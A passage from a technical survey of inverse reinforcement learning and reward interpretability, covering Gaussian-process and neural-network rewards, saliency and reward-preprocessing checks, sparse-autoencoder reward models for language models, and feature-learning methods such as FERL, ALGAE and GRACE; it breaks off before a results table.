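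The relevance weights don't show whether an input raises or lowers the reward. Since u enters the prior only through uᵀK⁻¹u, a reward and its negative are equally plausible under the same weights. A driver who seeks out police cars and one who avoids them could have identical weights. The weights also don't show how inputs combine. A driver who dislikes speeding near police and one who dislikes speed and police separately both need positive weights on the same two inputs.

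A high weight means that the reward can change over a short distance, not that the input has a large effect. In the two-point example, making the bumps ten times as wide lowers the weight from 1 to 0.01, yet the reward still rises by 1 between the two points. Relevance weights also depend on units, as the weights in a linear reward do.

A person has to look at the reward itself to see which way each input moves it and how the inputs combine. If only one or two inputs matter, a plot shows the whole reward. Howard, Gienger and colleagues drew such a plot in *Learning Utility Surfaces for Movement Selection*, for an earlier non-parametric method that also builds its cost from Gaussian kernels. They simulated an arm with three joints whose true cost grew with the squared distance from a comfortable posture, and inferred the cost from the movements alone. After 20 movements, a contour plot over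 two of the joints began to show the round shape of the true cost. That shape shows that there is one preferred posture and that moving either joint away from it raises the cost equally.

Even this plot leaves out the third joint. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs to plot, and each plot holds the other 18 inputs fixed. An effect that appears only when three inputs take unusual values together would be easy to miss.

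Slopes can help explain a reward function when plots can't. *Integrated Gradient attribution for Gaussian Processes with non-Gaussian likelihoods* (2022) applies techniques that use partial derivatives to measure how much each input contributes to a prediction. The sign of a derivative also restores some of the missing information about direction, though only locally. In the two-point example, increasing x raises the reward at x = 0.5, where the slope is 1.12, and lowers it at x = 2, where the slope is −0.70. Unlike a linear weight, which applies everywhere, a slope has to be checked again in each new situation.

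### Inputs, kernel and inducing points still need choosing

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) criticise earlier methods, including GPIRL, for relying on handcrafted features. They use a grid called Binary World, where every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood are blue, −1 if exactly five are blue, and 0 otherwise. The inputs are the colours of those nine cells.

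Here the assumption that similar situations earn similar rewards is badly wrong. Turning one red cell blue can change the reward from 1 to −1, while two neighbourhoods with four blue cells each earn the same reward even if they differ in eight of the nine positions. If every input is 0 or 1 and has a relevance weight of 0.5, the kernel gives a correlation of 0.78 for the first pair of neighbourhoods and 0.14 for the second. GPIRL did satisfactorily on the grids used for training but much worse than the deep version on new ones.

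Relevance weights wouldn't help a reader much either, because all nine cells matter equally and the weights don't show that the reward depends on how many are blue. If someone had supplied the number of blue cells as an input, the reward would depend on that one number and be easy to plot. But choosing that input is the same kind of work as choosing a basis function.

Jin and colleagues instead stack one Gaussian process on another. One layer converts the inputs into new coordinates, and the other maps those coordinates to rewards. States with equal rewards cluster in the new coordinates, and the learned rewards carry over to new grids much better. But nobody has named these coordinates, so the reward is harder to interpret even though it is more accurate.

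The kernel is a choice of basis functions in disguise. Under Mercer's theorem, which *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, a kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite set of basis functions, and every reward it allows is a weighted sum of them. For the kernel in the two-point example, one such set is

φₘ(x) = exp(−x²/2) xᵐ/√(m!), for m = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

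Multiplying φₘ(x) by φₘ(x′) and adding over all m gives exactly exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Among all the weighted sums that pass through the known points, the Gaussian process selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 1.58 in the example. So the method replaces a short list of terms that somebody wrote with an infinite list and a preference for small weights. Much of the choice between rewards depends on this preference, which doesn't come from the behaviour.

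This kernel favours smooth rewards, but a rule about staying two car-lengths from police has a sharp threshold. For continuous inputs, Levine's group therefore used a kernel that first passes each input through an S-shaped curve, so the reward can change quickly in one region and slowly elsewhere. The curve suits the rewards in their tests, which were all constant within regions. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the true reward would have less basis for choosing a kernel.

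*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explicitly replaces the assumption that the reward is linear in given features with the much weaker assumption that it belongs to the set of functions the kernel allows. This assumption still plays the same role as Abbeel and Ng's "known features".

The choice of inducing points also matters. Levine and colleagues say that simply using the states visited in the demonstrations often works. But the formula returns a reward near zero for any state far from every inducing point, whatever the agent did. Suppose a delivery robot's demonstrator always drives around a glass door, and no visited state resembles going through it. The inferred reward for breaking the glass is then about zero, which may be higher than the reward for driving up a steep hill.

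Their experiments also used random states as inducing points. If one of these lies near the glass door, the method can lower the reward there because the demonstrator kept away. Using every state would be safest, but inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. On a grid of 1,024 cells, using every cell takes roughly a thousand times as much work at each step as using 100.

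### Knowing where the estimate is weak

A standard deviation can show that a state is unlike anything the method has learned about, whereas a single fitted linear weight applies with the same confidence everywhere. GPIRL makes little use of this advantage. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the inducing rewards determine all the others exactly, and on new roads it uses only the average curve.

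Levine and colleagues propose two uses for the uncertainty as future work. A cautious policy could avoid states whose reward is very uncertain, which would keep the delivery robot away from the glass. An interactive system could request expert demonstrations in those states.

For either purpose, the standard deviations in the two-point table are too small. They are calculated as if the rewards at the inducing points were known, but IRL only infers them. The same formula gives a standard deviation of zero even at a random inducing point that no demonstration went near. A useful warning has to include the uncertainty about u itself. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of Bayesian work that estimates a distribution over rewards, partly to make policies robust and to choose which demonstrations to request.

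Lee, Choi and Oh deal more directly with the lack of data in places that experts avoid. Their version of the Gaussian-process reward also learns from demonstrations of what not to do. This would solve the glass door problem if someone thought to include that mistake in the demonstrations, preferably using a simulator.

A Gaussian process's standard deviation cannot show that an input is missing. If sun were not an input, the standard deviation would be the same for the walker's sunny routes as for shady ones of the same length and climb.

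### Kernels in later work

Kernel methods can also avoid the choice of inducing points. Inverse optimisation learns what a decision-maker minimises from pairs of situations and decisions, and *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization* (2024) extends it from a fixed set of features to the infinite set that a kernel allows. Searching an infinite set sounds hopeless, but a result called the representer theorem reduces it to a finite problem. The best function always has the form

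f*(s) = Σᵢ K(ŝᵢ, s)αᵢ,

with one bump for each recorded situation ŝᵢ. The reason is that any part of a function that can't be built from these bumps has no effect on its values at the recorded situations. That part can't improve the fit, and it increases the penalty on the function's size, so removing it always helps.

The theorem doesn't make GPIRL's problem equally small, because the best action in a decision process depends on the rewards in states the agent might reach later. The sum would therefore need a bump for every state, not just the visited ones.

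In tests on simulated walking robots, the kernel version did far better than plain inverse optimisation and was broadly competitive with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. The scores measure how well the robots walk, so they are evidence that the method imitates well, but not that it recovers the demonstrator's objective. The coefficients αᵢ are no easier to interpret than those in the two-point example, and there is one for each recorded situation. Memory also becomes a serious limit, since with 100,000 situations K would have 10 billion entries and need about 80 gigabytes.

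By 2025 the Gaussian-process reward was established enough for a review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), to use it as its formulation of Bayesian IRL. Objectworld is also still in use. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) tests its method there, but in that paper "nonparametric" means that the method does not fix in advance how many different rewards there are among the mixed group of experts who provide the demonstrations.

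The clearest recent comparison with a linear reward is in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025). A mean-field game has so many agents that each one responds to the overall distribution of the others, as drivers respond to traffic. Anahtarci and colleagues simulated a routing game in which the drivers' preferences reverse depending on the state. The kernel reward reduced the error in the recovered policy by more than a factor of ten compared with a linear reward that had about as many parameters, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more parameters. They designed the game to show this advantage, and a linear reward could presumably represent the reversal too if it included the right product term, but with the kernel they didn't have to guess that term.

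## Neural-network rewards and the attempts to read them afterwards

With a Gaussian-process reward, someone still has to choose the kernel, which determines which situations count as similar. A neural network can learn this from the behaviour too, but none of its thousands or even billions of weights stands for a named quantity.

### Passing the error back through the network

A network computes the reward in layers of simple units. A typical unit adds up its inputs with certain weights and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. This is enough to express the driver who minds speeding only when police are near. If x₁ is 1 for speeding and x₂ is 1 when police are near, the unit

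h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals 1 only when both are true. The reward −h is then exactly the one that no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can express. FIRL had to search for this conjunction, whereas a network can reach it through many small changes to its weights.

Wulfmeier and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to make those changes under the maximum-entropy model. If g(s, θ) is the reward that a network with weights θ gives to state s, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

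∂L/∂θ = Σₛ [μ_D(s) − E μ(s)] · ∂g(s, θ)/∂θ.

The bracket is the frequency with which the demonstrations visit a state minus the frequency the model predicts under the current reward. When this difference is positive, the reward there should rise. The last factor measures how much each weight affects that state's reward, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this factor is φ(s), and the formula reduces to the difference in feature counts that Ziebart and his coauthors used.

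Suppose the network already contains the unit h but sets the reward to −0.5h. The driver speeds past police in 1% of the recorded moments, and the model predicts 11%, so the bracket is −0.1. The gradient for the output weight is also −0.1, which correctly makes the penalty heavier. The gradient for the weight on x₁ is −0.1 × −0.5 = 0.05, so that weight grows too. This makes h slightly positive even when the driver speeds on an empty road, so the network now penalises something she doesn't mind. Later updates can correct this, because the model will predict less speeding on empty roads than the data contain. Correcting the reward for one state usually changes the rewards of others, which helps the network generalise but also makes individual weights hard to interpret.

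In tests on objectworld, where 30% of the demonstrator's actions were random, a network with two hidden layers needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to perform as well, and was slightly more likely to fit irrelevant colours. On Binary World, where the reward depends on how many of nine cells are blue, the network did much better than GPIRL and Choi and Kim's conjunctions.

Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that conjunctions would need a separate term for each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods. In fact 252 are enough, since the others earn nothing, but that is still a lot. A network can do it with four hidden units. If n is the number of blue cells, the reward is

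r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6),

which equals 1 at n = 4, −1 at n = 5 and 0 everywhere else. Anyone who saw the network in this form could work out the rule. But nothing in the training favours this form over the many others that give the same rewards, most of which spread the rule over more units.

In a further test, the researchers removed the ready-made distances and neighbourhood colours and gave the network only the object, if any, in each cell. The network had to learn the spatial features itself, using filters that cover 3 by 3 cells. This took more demonstrations, but the results approached those with the ready-made features. Two layers of such filters cover a window of 5 by 5 cells, so if the later layers process each cell separately, nothing outside that window can affect a cell's reward. Whoever chooses the filter width is therefore also deciding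 what could matter to the agent.

### Costs for a robot that has to touch things

The method above computes a policy for the whole grid after every update, which requires a model of how the environment behaves. Nobody has such a model for a robot arm pushing a plate into a rack. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the model with samples from the robot.

To compute probabilities under the maximum-entropy model, the method needs Z, the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over every possible trajectory τ with cost c(τ). It estimates Z from M sampled trajectories. The quantity to minimise is then

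(1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log [(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)],

with N demonstrations τᵢ and with q(τⱼ) as the probability of drawing sample τⱼ. The first term lowers the cost of the demonstrations. The second raises the cost of the alternatives, especially the cheap ones, and dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others.

The estimate is poor if the samples miss the trajectories that have a low cost under the current cost function. Kalakrishnan's group had sampled around the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues instead train a controller on the current cost function, sample from the controller, update the cost function with the samples and repeat. If the cost function wrongly gives a careless movement a low cost, the controller will soon produce that movement and the next update will raise its cost, but the robot has to make the mistake first.

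The researchers guided a PR2 robot's arms through 25 to 30 demonstrations each of two tasks, putting a plate into a slot in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup. With a cost function they had written by hand for the plate task, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. The table gives the success rates. The earlier method draws all its samples from a fixed distribution.

| Task and type of cost | Earlier sampling method | Controller trained along with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost |
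|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, "affine" | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The affine cost is more flexible than its name suggests. It is the squared length of Ax + b, where x holds the inputs, plus a fixed penalty on torque. Expanding the square gives a weighted sum of the inputs, their squares and their products, the same kinds of term that Baimukashev and colleagues later used as candidates. Such terms were apparently not enough on this task, though one failed search with 120 samples doesn't rule out that a cost of this form would have worked.

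The last column matters most to anyone who wants to know the objective. The controller that learned alongside the cost usually poured the almonds successfully, but the finished cost worked poorly when a new controller had to use it for a different cup position. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their costs for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and point out that one can keep the controller and discard the cost. Discarding it makes sense if the goal is a robot that pours, but it gives up on inferring an objective that carries over to new situations.

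The claim that the method needs no hand-made features also has limits. For the plate, the cost network received the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target, so the researchers had supplied the goal's location. For the almonds, it also received visual features from a separately trained network, because learning a cost directly from pixels failed. The researchers also fixed the overall form of the cost and added two regularisers, which are penalties that favour some costs over others whatever the demonstrations contain. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls over time. The other discourages the cost from rising during a demonstration, which assumes that the demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal. That assumption suits pouring but would not suit stirring.

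### The objection from the study of movement

Researchers who study human movement often avoid networks on principle. Mehrdad and colleagues, in their paper on learning from few observations, accept that a weighted sum is more restrictive but prefer it because people can interpret it and standard optimal-control software can use it directly. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, grant that network methods are useful in engineering but write that they "may not provide a computational level explanation of behavior". Such an explanation identifies a behaviour's goal and shows why the behaviour serves it.

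Their own model of a reach has three weights, on the hand's final velocity, its final acceleration and the effort of the movement. Unlike the studies of reaching for a bar, it also includes noise that grows with the motor command. Inferring the weights without that noise would leave them just as easy to interpret, but in simulations it raised their error on a logarithmic scale from 0.027 to 1.766, about 65 times as large.

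The objection has some merit, but a readable cost is an explanation only if it is roughly correct. Both papers give interpretability as a reason for their choice of method, but neither tests how much a person learns from either kind of cost. Other researchers have at least tried to find out what a learned network reward responds to.

### Changing the picture to test the explanation

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue for examining the reward as well as a policy trained on it, because if the policy does badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault. They also expect objectives to stay simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve them, even as that behaviour grows more complex.

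They trained networks to predict the true reward from labelled examples, which ought to be easier than inferring it from behaviour, as IRL does. In one test, an agent moved around a grid with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The network received pictures of the grid before and after each move.

To see which pixels mattered, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the predicted reward. The resulting saliency map showed that the network used almost only the second picture. This was odd, because once the agent covers the goal, only the first picture shows where the goal was. They guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives a reward of 1 if no goal is visible and 0 if one is.

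They then made pictures to test the guess. When they removed the goal, the network predicted a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When there were two goals and the agent reached one, it predicted about 0, and with many goals it predicted a large negative number. The check is convincing because the two rules give different rewards for each picture, and the network's predictions matched the wrong rule every time.

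The wrong rule did little harm in a grid with two goals, where a policy trained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal earned about 0 and everything else earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues note that the learned reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that destroyed all the goals, because the agent would head straight for that object.

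In the video game Seaquest, the network predicted the reward mainly by checking whether the score on the screen changed. Its predictions became very noisy when the researchers hid the score. Yet with the score hidden, policies trained on the learned reward reached 58% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward under the same conditions, compared with only 41% when the score was visible. The map correctly showed what the network relied on, but not how much removing it would hurt the policy.

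Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already criticised the use of saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found that explanations drawn from the maps were often subjective and impossible to refute, and recommended using the maps for exploration instead. In the grid experiment, the map only suggested a rule, and the evidence came from the altered pictures.

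### Removing differences that do not affect behaviour

Part of what makes a learned reward look complicated may have no effect on behaviour. In Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, the remedy is to replace a reward with the simplest equivalent one before anybody looks at it. They change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′ = r + γp(s′) − p(s),

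where p can be any function of the state. This resembles the altered rewards that Rawat and Rust describe, but it uses the state that the agent actually reaches, not the average over possible next states. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same even if the environment changes.

Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. It earns 1 for reaching C, where the episode ends, and nothing otherwise. Setting p to 5 at A, 2 at B and 0 at C gives an equivalent reward that looks very different.

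| Step | Original reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 0 | −3.2 |
| B to A | 0 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 |

Going from A straight to C earns −3.2 − 0.9 = −4.1, and staying at A forever earns −5, so heading for C is still better by 0.9, as before. A reader of the last column would probably conclude instead that the agent wants to get away from C. Jenner and Gleave's algorithm looks for the p that makes the rewards as small as possible on average, or as smooth as possible over time. Here it could undo the disguise completely.

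When Jenner and Gleave disguised a simple reward themselves, the method recovered it. They also tried the method on rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons. On the grid, where the learned reward was a table with a separate value for each move, the results remained noisy and hard to understand. On the mountain car, where small neural networks computed the reward, the results were clearly simpler than the learned rewards but also noisy. Since the method had recovered the reward they disguised, Jenner and Gleave reasonably conclude that the remaining noise is mostly real error in the learned rewards. Even an unreadable result therefore suggests that the reward is wrong and not merely disguised.

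*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead explains a reward through alternative trajectories. It leaves the reward as it is because building one in a readable form, such as a decision tree, can make the method perform worse. Performance does drop in some cases, as with the almonds, but newer work on language models suggests that it doesn't always.

### Sparse autoencoders on the reward models of language models

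Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a large language model that outputs a score instead of text. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. The observed behaviour is people's choices between texts, and the inferred objective is encoded in the reward model's billions of parameters.

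A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-describes a language model's internal activity, which at any point in the model is a list of numbers x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z, keeps the K largest entries, sets the others to zero and approximates x from what is left. Researchers hope that each entry of z, called a feature, will respond to one recognisable thing.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the reward directly from these features. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, attach a trained autoencoder to the activity at the end of the answer, and set

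r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

This is again the weighted sum of Abbeel and Ng. In the eight-billion-parameter version, M is 65,536, and at most 192 features are active for any answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o generates a description of each feature from passages that activate it. Feature 17289, described as "harmful actions and advice", has a negative weight, and a feature concerning calculations and programming has a positive one.

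The readable form did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the largest version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model of 7.5 billion parameters and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the autoencoder contributed more than extra parameters. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, well below the leading models.

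To check the explanation, the researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, and all other scores barely changed. Multiplying weight wᵢ by c changes a score by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, so the test mainly shows where the feature is active. This is useful evidence that the feature tracks safe answers on new data, but it doesn't show that any other feature's description is right, and some are doubtful. The passages for a feature described as "ethical considerations" include an ordinary closing line offering further help. Those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases.

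In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) leave the reward model intact and use an autoencoder only to inspect it. They rank 16,384 features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers, and keep the 32 that GPT-4o gives the top rating for relevance to safety. To check GPT-4o, they compare its ratings with human ratings on 500 random features. Over 80% were identical, and none differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

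This shows that GPT-4o judges the example passages much as people do. But both saw the same passages, so they could agree and still be wrong about what else activates the feature. GPT-4o describes the top-ranked feature as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet its reported score is +0.59, which by the paper's formula means it is more active in the preferred answers. Refusals may activate the feature by mentioning the harm they refuse, or the score may be missing a minus sign. Either way, readers can't tell from the label alone whether the feature counts for or against an answer.

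A further experiment provides better evidence. Altering the training pairs that these features pick out changed the safety of new reward models but hardly affected their general chat performance. *SparseRM* (2025) returns to using such features in the reward itself, with a small scoring layer on top of those that matter for preferences.

### Whether the extracted list is a basis

Zhang's group defines the reward as a weighted sum of features, so the features are mathematically a basis for it, but nobody fixed that basis beforehand. The researchers freeze the autoencoder but continue to train the layers beneath it while they fit the weights, so the passages that activate a given feature can change during the fitting. They name the feature only afterwards, using another language model to guess what it means. The data therefore determine both the meaning and the weight of each feature, whereas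 with a hand-made list a person decides what each term means and the data determine only its weight.

The sum accounts for the whole score, but the list of names is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues report that they usually obtain fewer interpretable features than M, because some features are hardly ever active and the set of passages is limited. A feature that is inactive in those passages gets no description but still has a weight, and it could determine the score in an unusual situation. The collision term in the delivery robot's objective would be easy to miss in the same way.

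The features in *SAFER* form a weaker kind of list, because part of the score may come from something that none of the 16,384 features captures. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly, and the score depends on the original activity and on later layers that can combine features nonlinearly.

Even a complete list of correctly named features would describe only the reward model. If people had preferred certain answers for a reason the model never learned, no autoencoder could extract that reason from it. A reader would have to notice that it was missing from the list, which is much harder with 65,536 entries than with two.

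### Readable but incomplete, or opaque but accurate

A readable model can do harm because it is convincing. Suppose a town planner reads in such a model that the walker minds only length and climb, and has the trees along route E felled. According to the model, this won't affect which route he takes. An accurate network with sun among its inputs could have shown the planner that the walker would stop using E, even if nobody understood how the network worked.

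Michaud and colleagues prefer to analyse a complex reward directly rather than explain it by fitting a simple model to it, since the original "may harbor failure modes that are not captured in a simplified model". They add that their own methods can also create a false sense of security, because finding no problem doesn't mean that there is none.

The reply is persuasive only if the opaque model keeps predicting well where it matters. The grid network was almost perfectly accurate on familiar grids while using the wrong rule, and the almond cost often failed when the cup moved. An analyst who knows only that such a model has predicted well so far has little reason to trust it after a change. With a short list, someone who knows the town can at least object that shade is missing. The planner could also have tested the network by changing the sun input and watching the prediction, but only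 if he had thought of sun.

One can also use the network to check the list of named terms for omissions. If a network with many inputs predicts new choices much better than a weighted sum of the few terms on the list, the list probably lacks something. This test can reveal an omission nobody has thought of, provided the data include the missing factor. A large difference in accuracy doesn't identify the missing term, but it is a good reason not to rely on the list yet.

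## Features taught by people or written by language models

Somebody still has to name any feature missing from the list. A person working with a robot can often do this because she knows what she was trying to correct. Researchers have also begun asking language models to name missing features.

### Noticing that no weighting explains a correction

Before a robot can ask for a missing feature, it has to notice that its features don't account for what the person did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect this with a number that most methods fix in advance. In their version of the maximum-entropy model, a person with weights θ produces a trajectory x with probability

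P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)).

Here θ·Φ(x) is the cost of the trajectory, and β measures how reliably the person keeps that cost low. At β = 0 she moves at random, and at a very large β she almost always picks the lowest-cost trajectory. Doubling θ and halving β would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the length of θ is fixed at one. The robot infers θ and β together. If the most plausible β is low for every θ, no weighting of the known features explains the behaviour well.

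Their example is a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. Its model has three features: efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying near the table, the robot's belief concentrated on the correct weights with the highest β. A real person's less exact demonstration gave the same weights with a lower β. A third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the features covered, so the belief spread almost evenly over all weights, at the lowest values of β.

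People often correct a robot with a single push instead of a full demonstration. For a push u, the estimate is

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Suppose that the robot's only feature is distance to the table. Someone who pushes down with 3 newtons and sideways with 0.5 has wasted little effort, since 9.25 − 9 = 0.25. If she pushes down with 3 and sideways with 4, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16 and β̂ is 64 times lower. She was probably trying to change something other than the distance to the table.

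The robot can then reduce its response to corrections it cannot explain. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot had a feature only for distance to the table. With a fixed β, the robot changed the weight on that feature and began to oscillate. With an estimated β, it largely left the weight alone but still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

This check can mislead, since a clumsy person can produce a low β even if the features are complete. A high β doesn't show that the features are complete either, since the check would not have flagged the walker's first choice. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and expect it to get worse as the robot's set of possible objectives becomes more expressive.

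### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu and a partly different team extended this work in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. When β̂ falls below a threshold, their robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. They call the method Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL).

People are bad at putting exact numbers on a feature, so in FERL they teach it by moving the robot's arm. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The states recorded during this movement form a feature trace. She gives several traces, in different directions and from different heights.

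A small neural network then learns to give each state a value that falls along every trace. It learns from pairs of states much as a chatbot's reward model learns from pairs of answers, with the earlier state in place of the preferred answer. Training also pushes the values at the start of all traces towards one common value and those at the end towards another. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, so ten such traces give 4,650.

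The robot adds the new feature to the weighted sum with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the earlier push that it could not explain. Alternatively, the person can teach every feature from scratch and then give a few demonstrations of the whole task.

The researchers first taught six features themselves on a real seven-joint arm and measured the error at 10,000 random positions. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. The most complicated feature, which penalised passing above or between two objects, was learned only roughly. Spurious correlations made it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so the results use one or the other. This means someone had already decided whether each feature concerned the cup's position or its orientation.

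In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. After practising on one feature, each gave ten traces for three others. The features they taught had much smaller errors than untrained networks. Their errors were not statistically significantly different from those of the experts' features (p = 0.096), but with only 12 people this is weak evidence that novices teach as well as experts.

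The team then compared the resulting rewards with neural-network rewards learned by deep maximum-entropy IRL. The table shows whether FERL's reward was closer to the true reward.

| Robot's starting point | Who taught the features | FERL closer to the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant feature missing | Experts, real arm | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| One relevant feature missing | Novices, simulator | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
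| No features, one to three needed | Experts, real arm | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| No features, one to three needed | Novices, simulator | No significant difference |

The baseline's demonstrations contained about twice as many states as FERL's traces, and even in the comparisons with novices it learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Given these advantages, the second row is good evidence that an imperfect named feature can be more useful than a flexible network with little data. The last row is inconclusive, though it suggests that errors add up when a reward combines several badly taught features.

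A FERL reward is partly readable. Someone who sees a weight of 10 on "laptop" knows what the teacher meant the feature to measure, but a network learned what it actually measures. If every trace had led the arm to the left, the network might have learned to measure how far left the arm was. The researchers checked for this error by moving the laptop. They also coloured the arm's positions by the learned value, which peaked above the laptop. A person can check one feature this way much more easily than a reward that mixes several.

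### Asking a language model what is missing

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, gave the teacher's job to GPT-4o. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. Fit weights for the current features with maximum-entropy IRL and compute the best trajectory under them.
2. Show GPT-4o this trajectory beside the person's, with a description of the scene, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
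3. Ask GPT-4o for code that computes the feature from the recorded states.
4. Add the feature, refit the weights, and stop once the computed trajectory is close enough to the person's.

Comparing trajectories is sensible because errors in a reward are hard to identify from its weights alone. The table gives results for scenes in which the relevant object had moved since training. The best possible trajectory under the true reward scores 1, and the worst scores 0.

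| Source of the reward | Avoid lava | Reach water | Avoid laptop | Keep cup upright | Avoid person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o lists all features at once, IRL sets weights | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o supplies features and weights | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IRL on the full state | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
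| Random trajectory | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ALGAE has a large advantage with the laptop and none with the person. Asking for every feature at once worked less well, and Peng and colleagues found many irrelevant features in the rewards that GPT-4o wrote by itself. A few demonstrations may not contain enough information to give all of these features a weight near zero.

The prompts made the task easier by narrowing the choice of features. On the grids, they asked for a feature based on the agent's position relative to visible objects, of which there were only a few. For the arm, they named a person and a laptop and mentioned that the cup was fragile and might slip. The experiments also used the true features to decide when to stop, which is impossible when a real user's objective is unknown. The experiments therefore show that GPT-4o can often pick the relevant quantity from a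 few candidates, but not that it can discover an unexpected one or recognise when the list of features is complete.

A language model can also choose the inputs to a reward instead of writing its terms. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses one to mark which components of the state matter, based on demonstrations and spoken or written instructions. Training then discourages dependence of the reward on any component marked irrelevant. This should reduce spurious correlations like those that affected FERL, but if the language model wrongly marks a component irrelevant, training will reduce the reward's dependence on something that matters.

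### Rewards written as programs

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) goes further and has a language model write the entire reward as a Python program. The model writes a first set of programs from expert trajectories, and an evolutionary search then improves them. The search repeatedly picks a program, favouring those with high scores, and gives the model its code along with states the program scored wrongly. The model writes a revised version, and the search keeps the best programs from the old and new sets.

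The score measures how well a program separates expert states from other states:

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)).

D(s) is the estimated probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes the recorded action. If π is 0.5, for example, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −3 gives D = 0.09. A good program therefore gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to non-expert states. The non-expert states come from a random policy at first. In some experiments, the researchers then trained a policy on the best program, added its trajectories to the non-expert states, and resumed the search.

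They compared GRACE with GAIL on four simulated walking robots. GAIL trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the network's output as a reward. The table shows average scores under the true reward.

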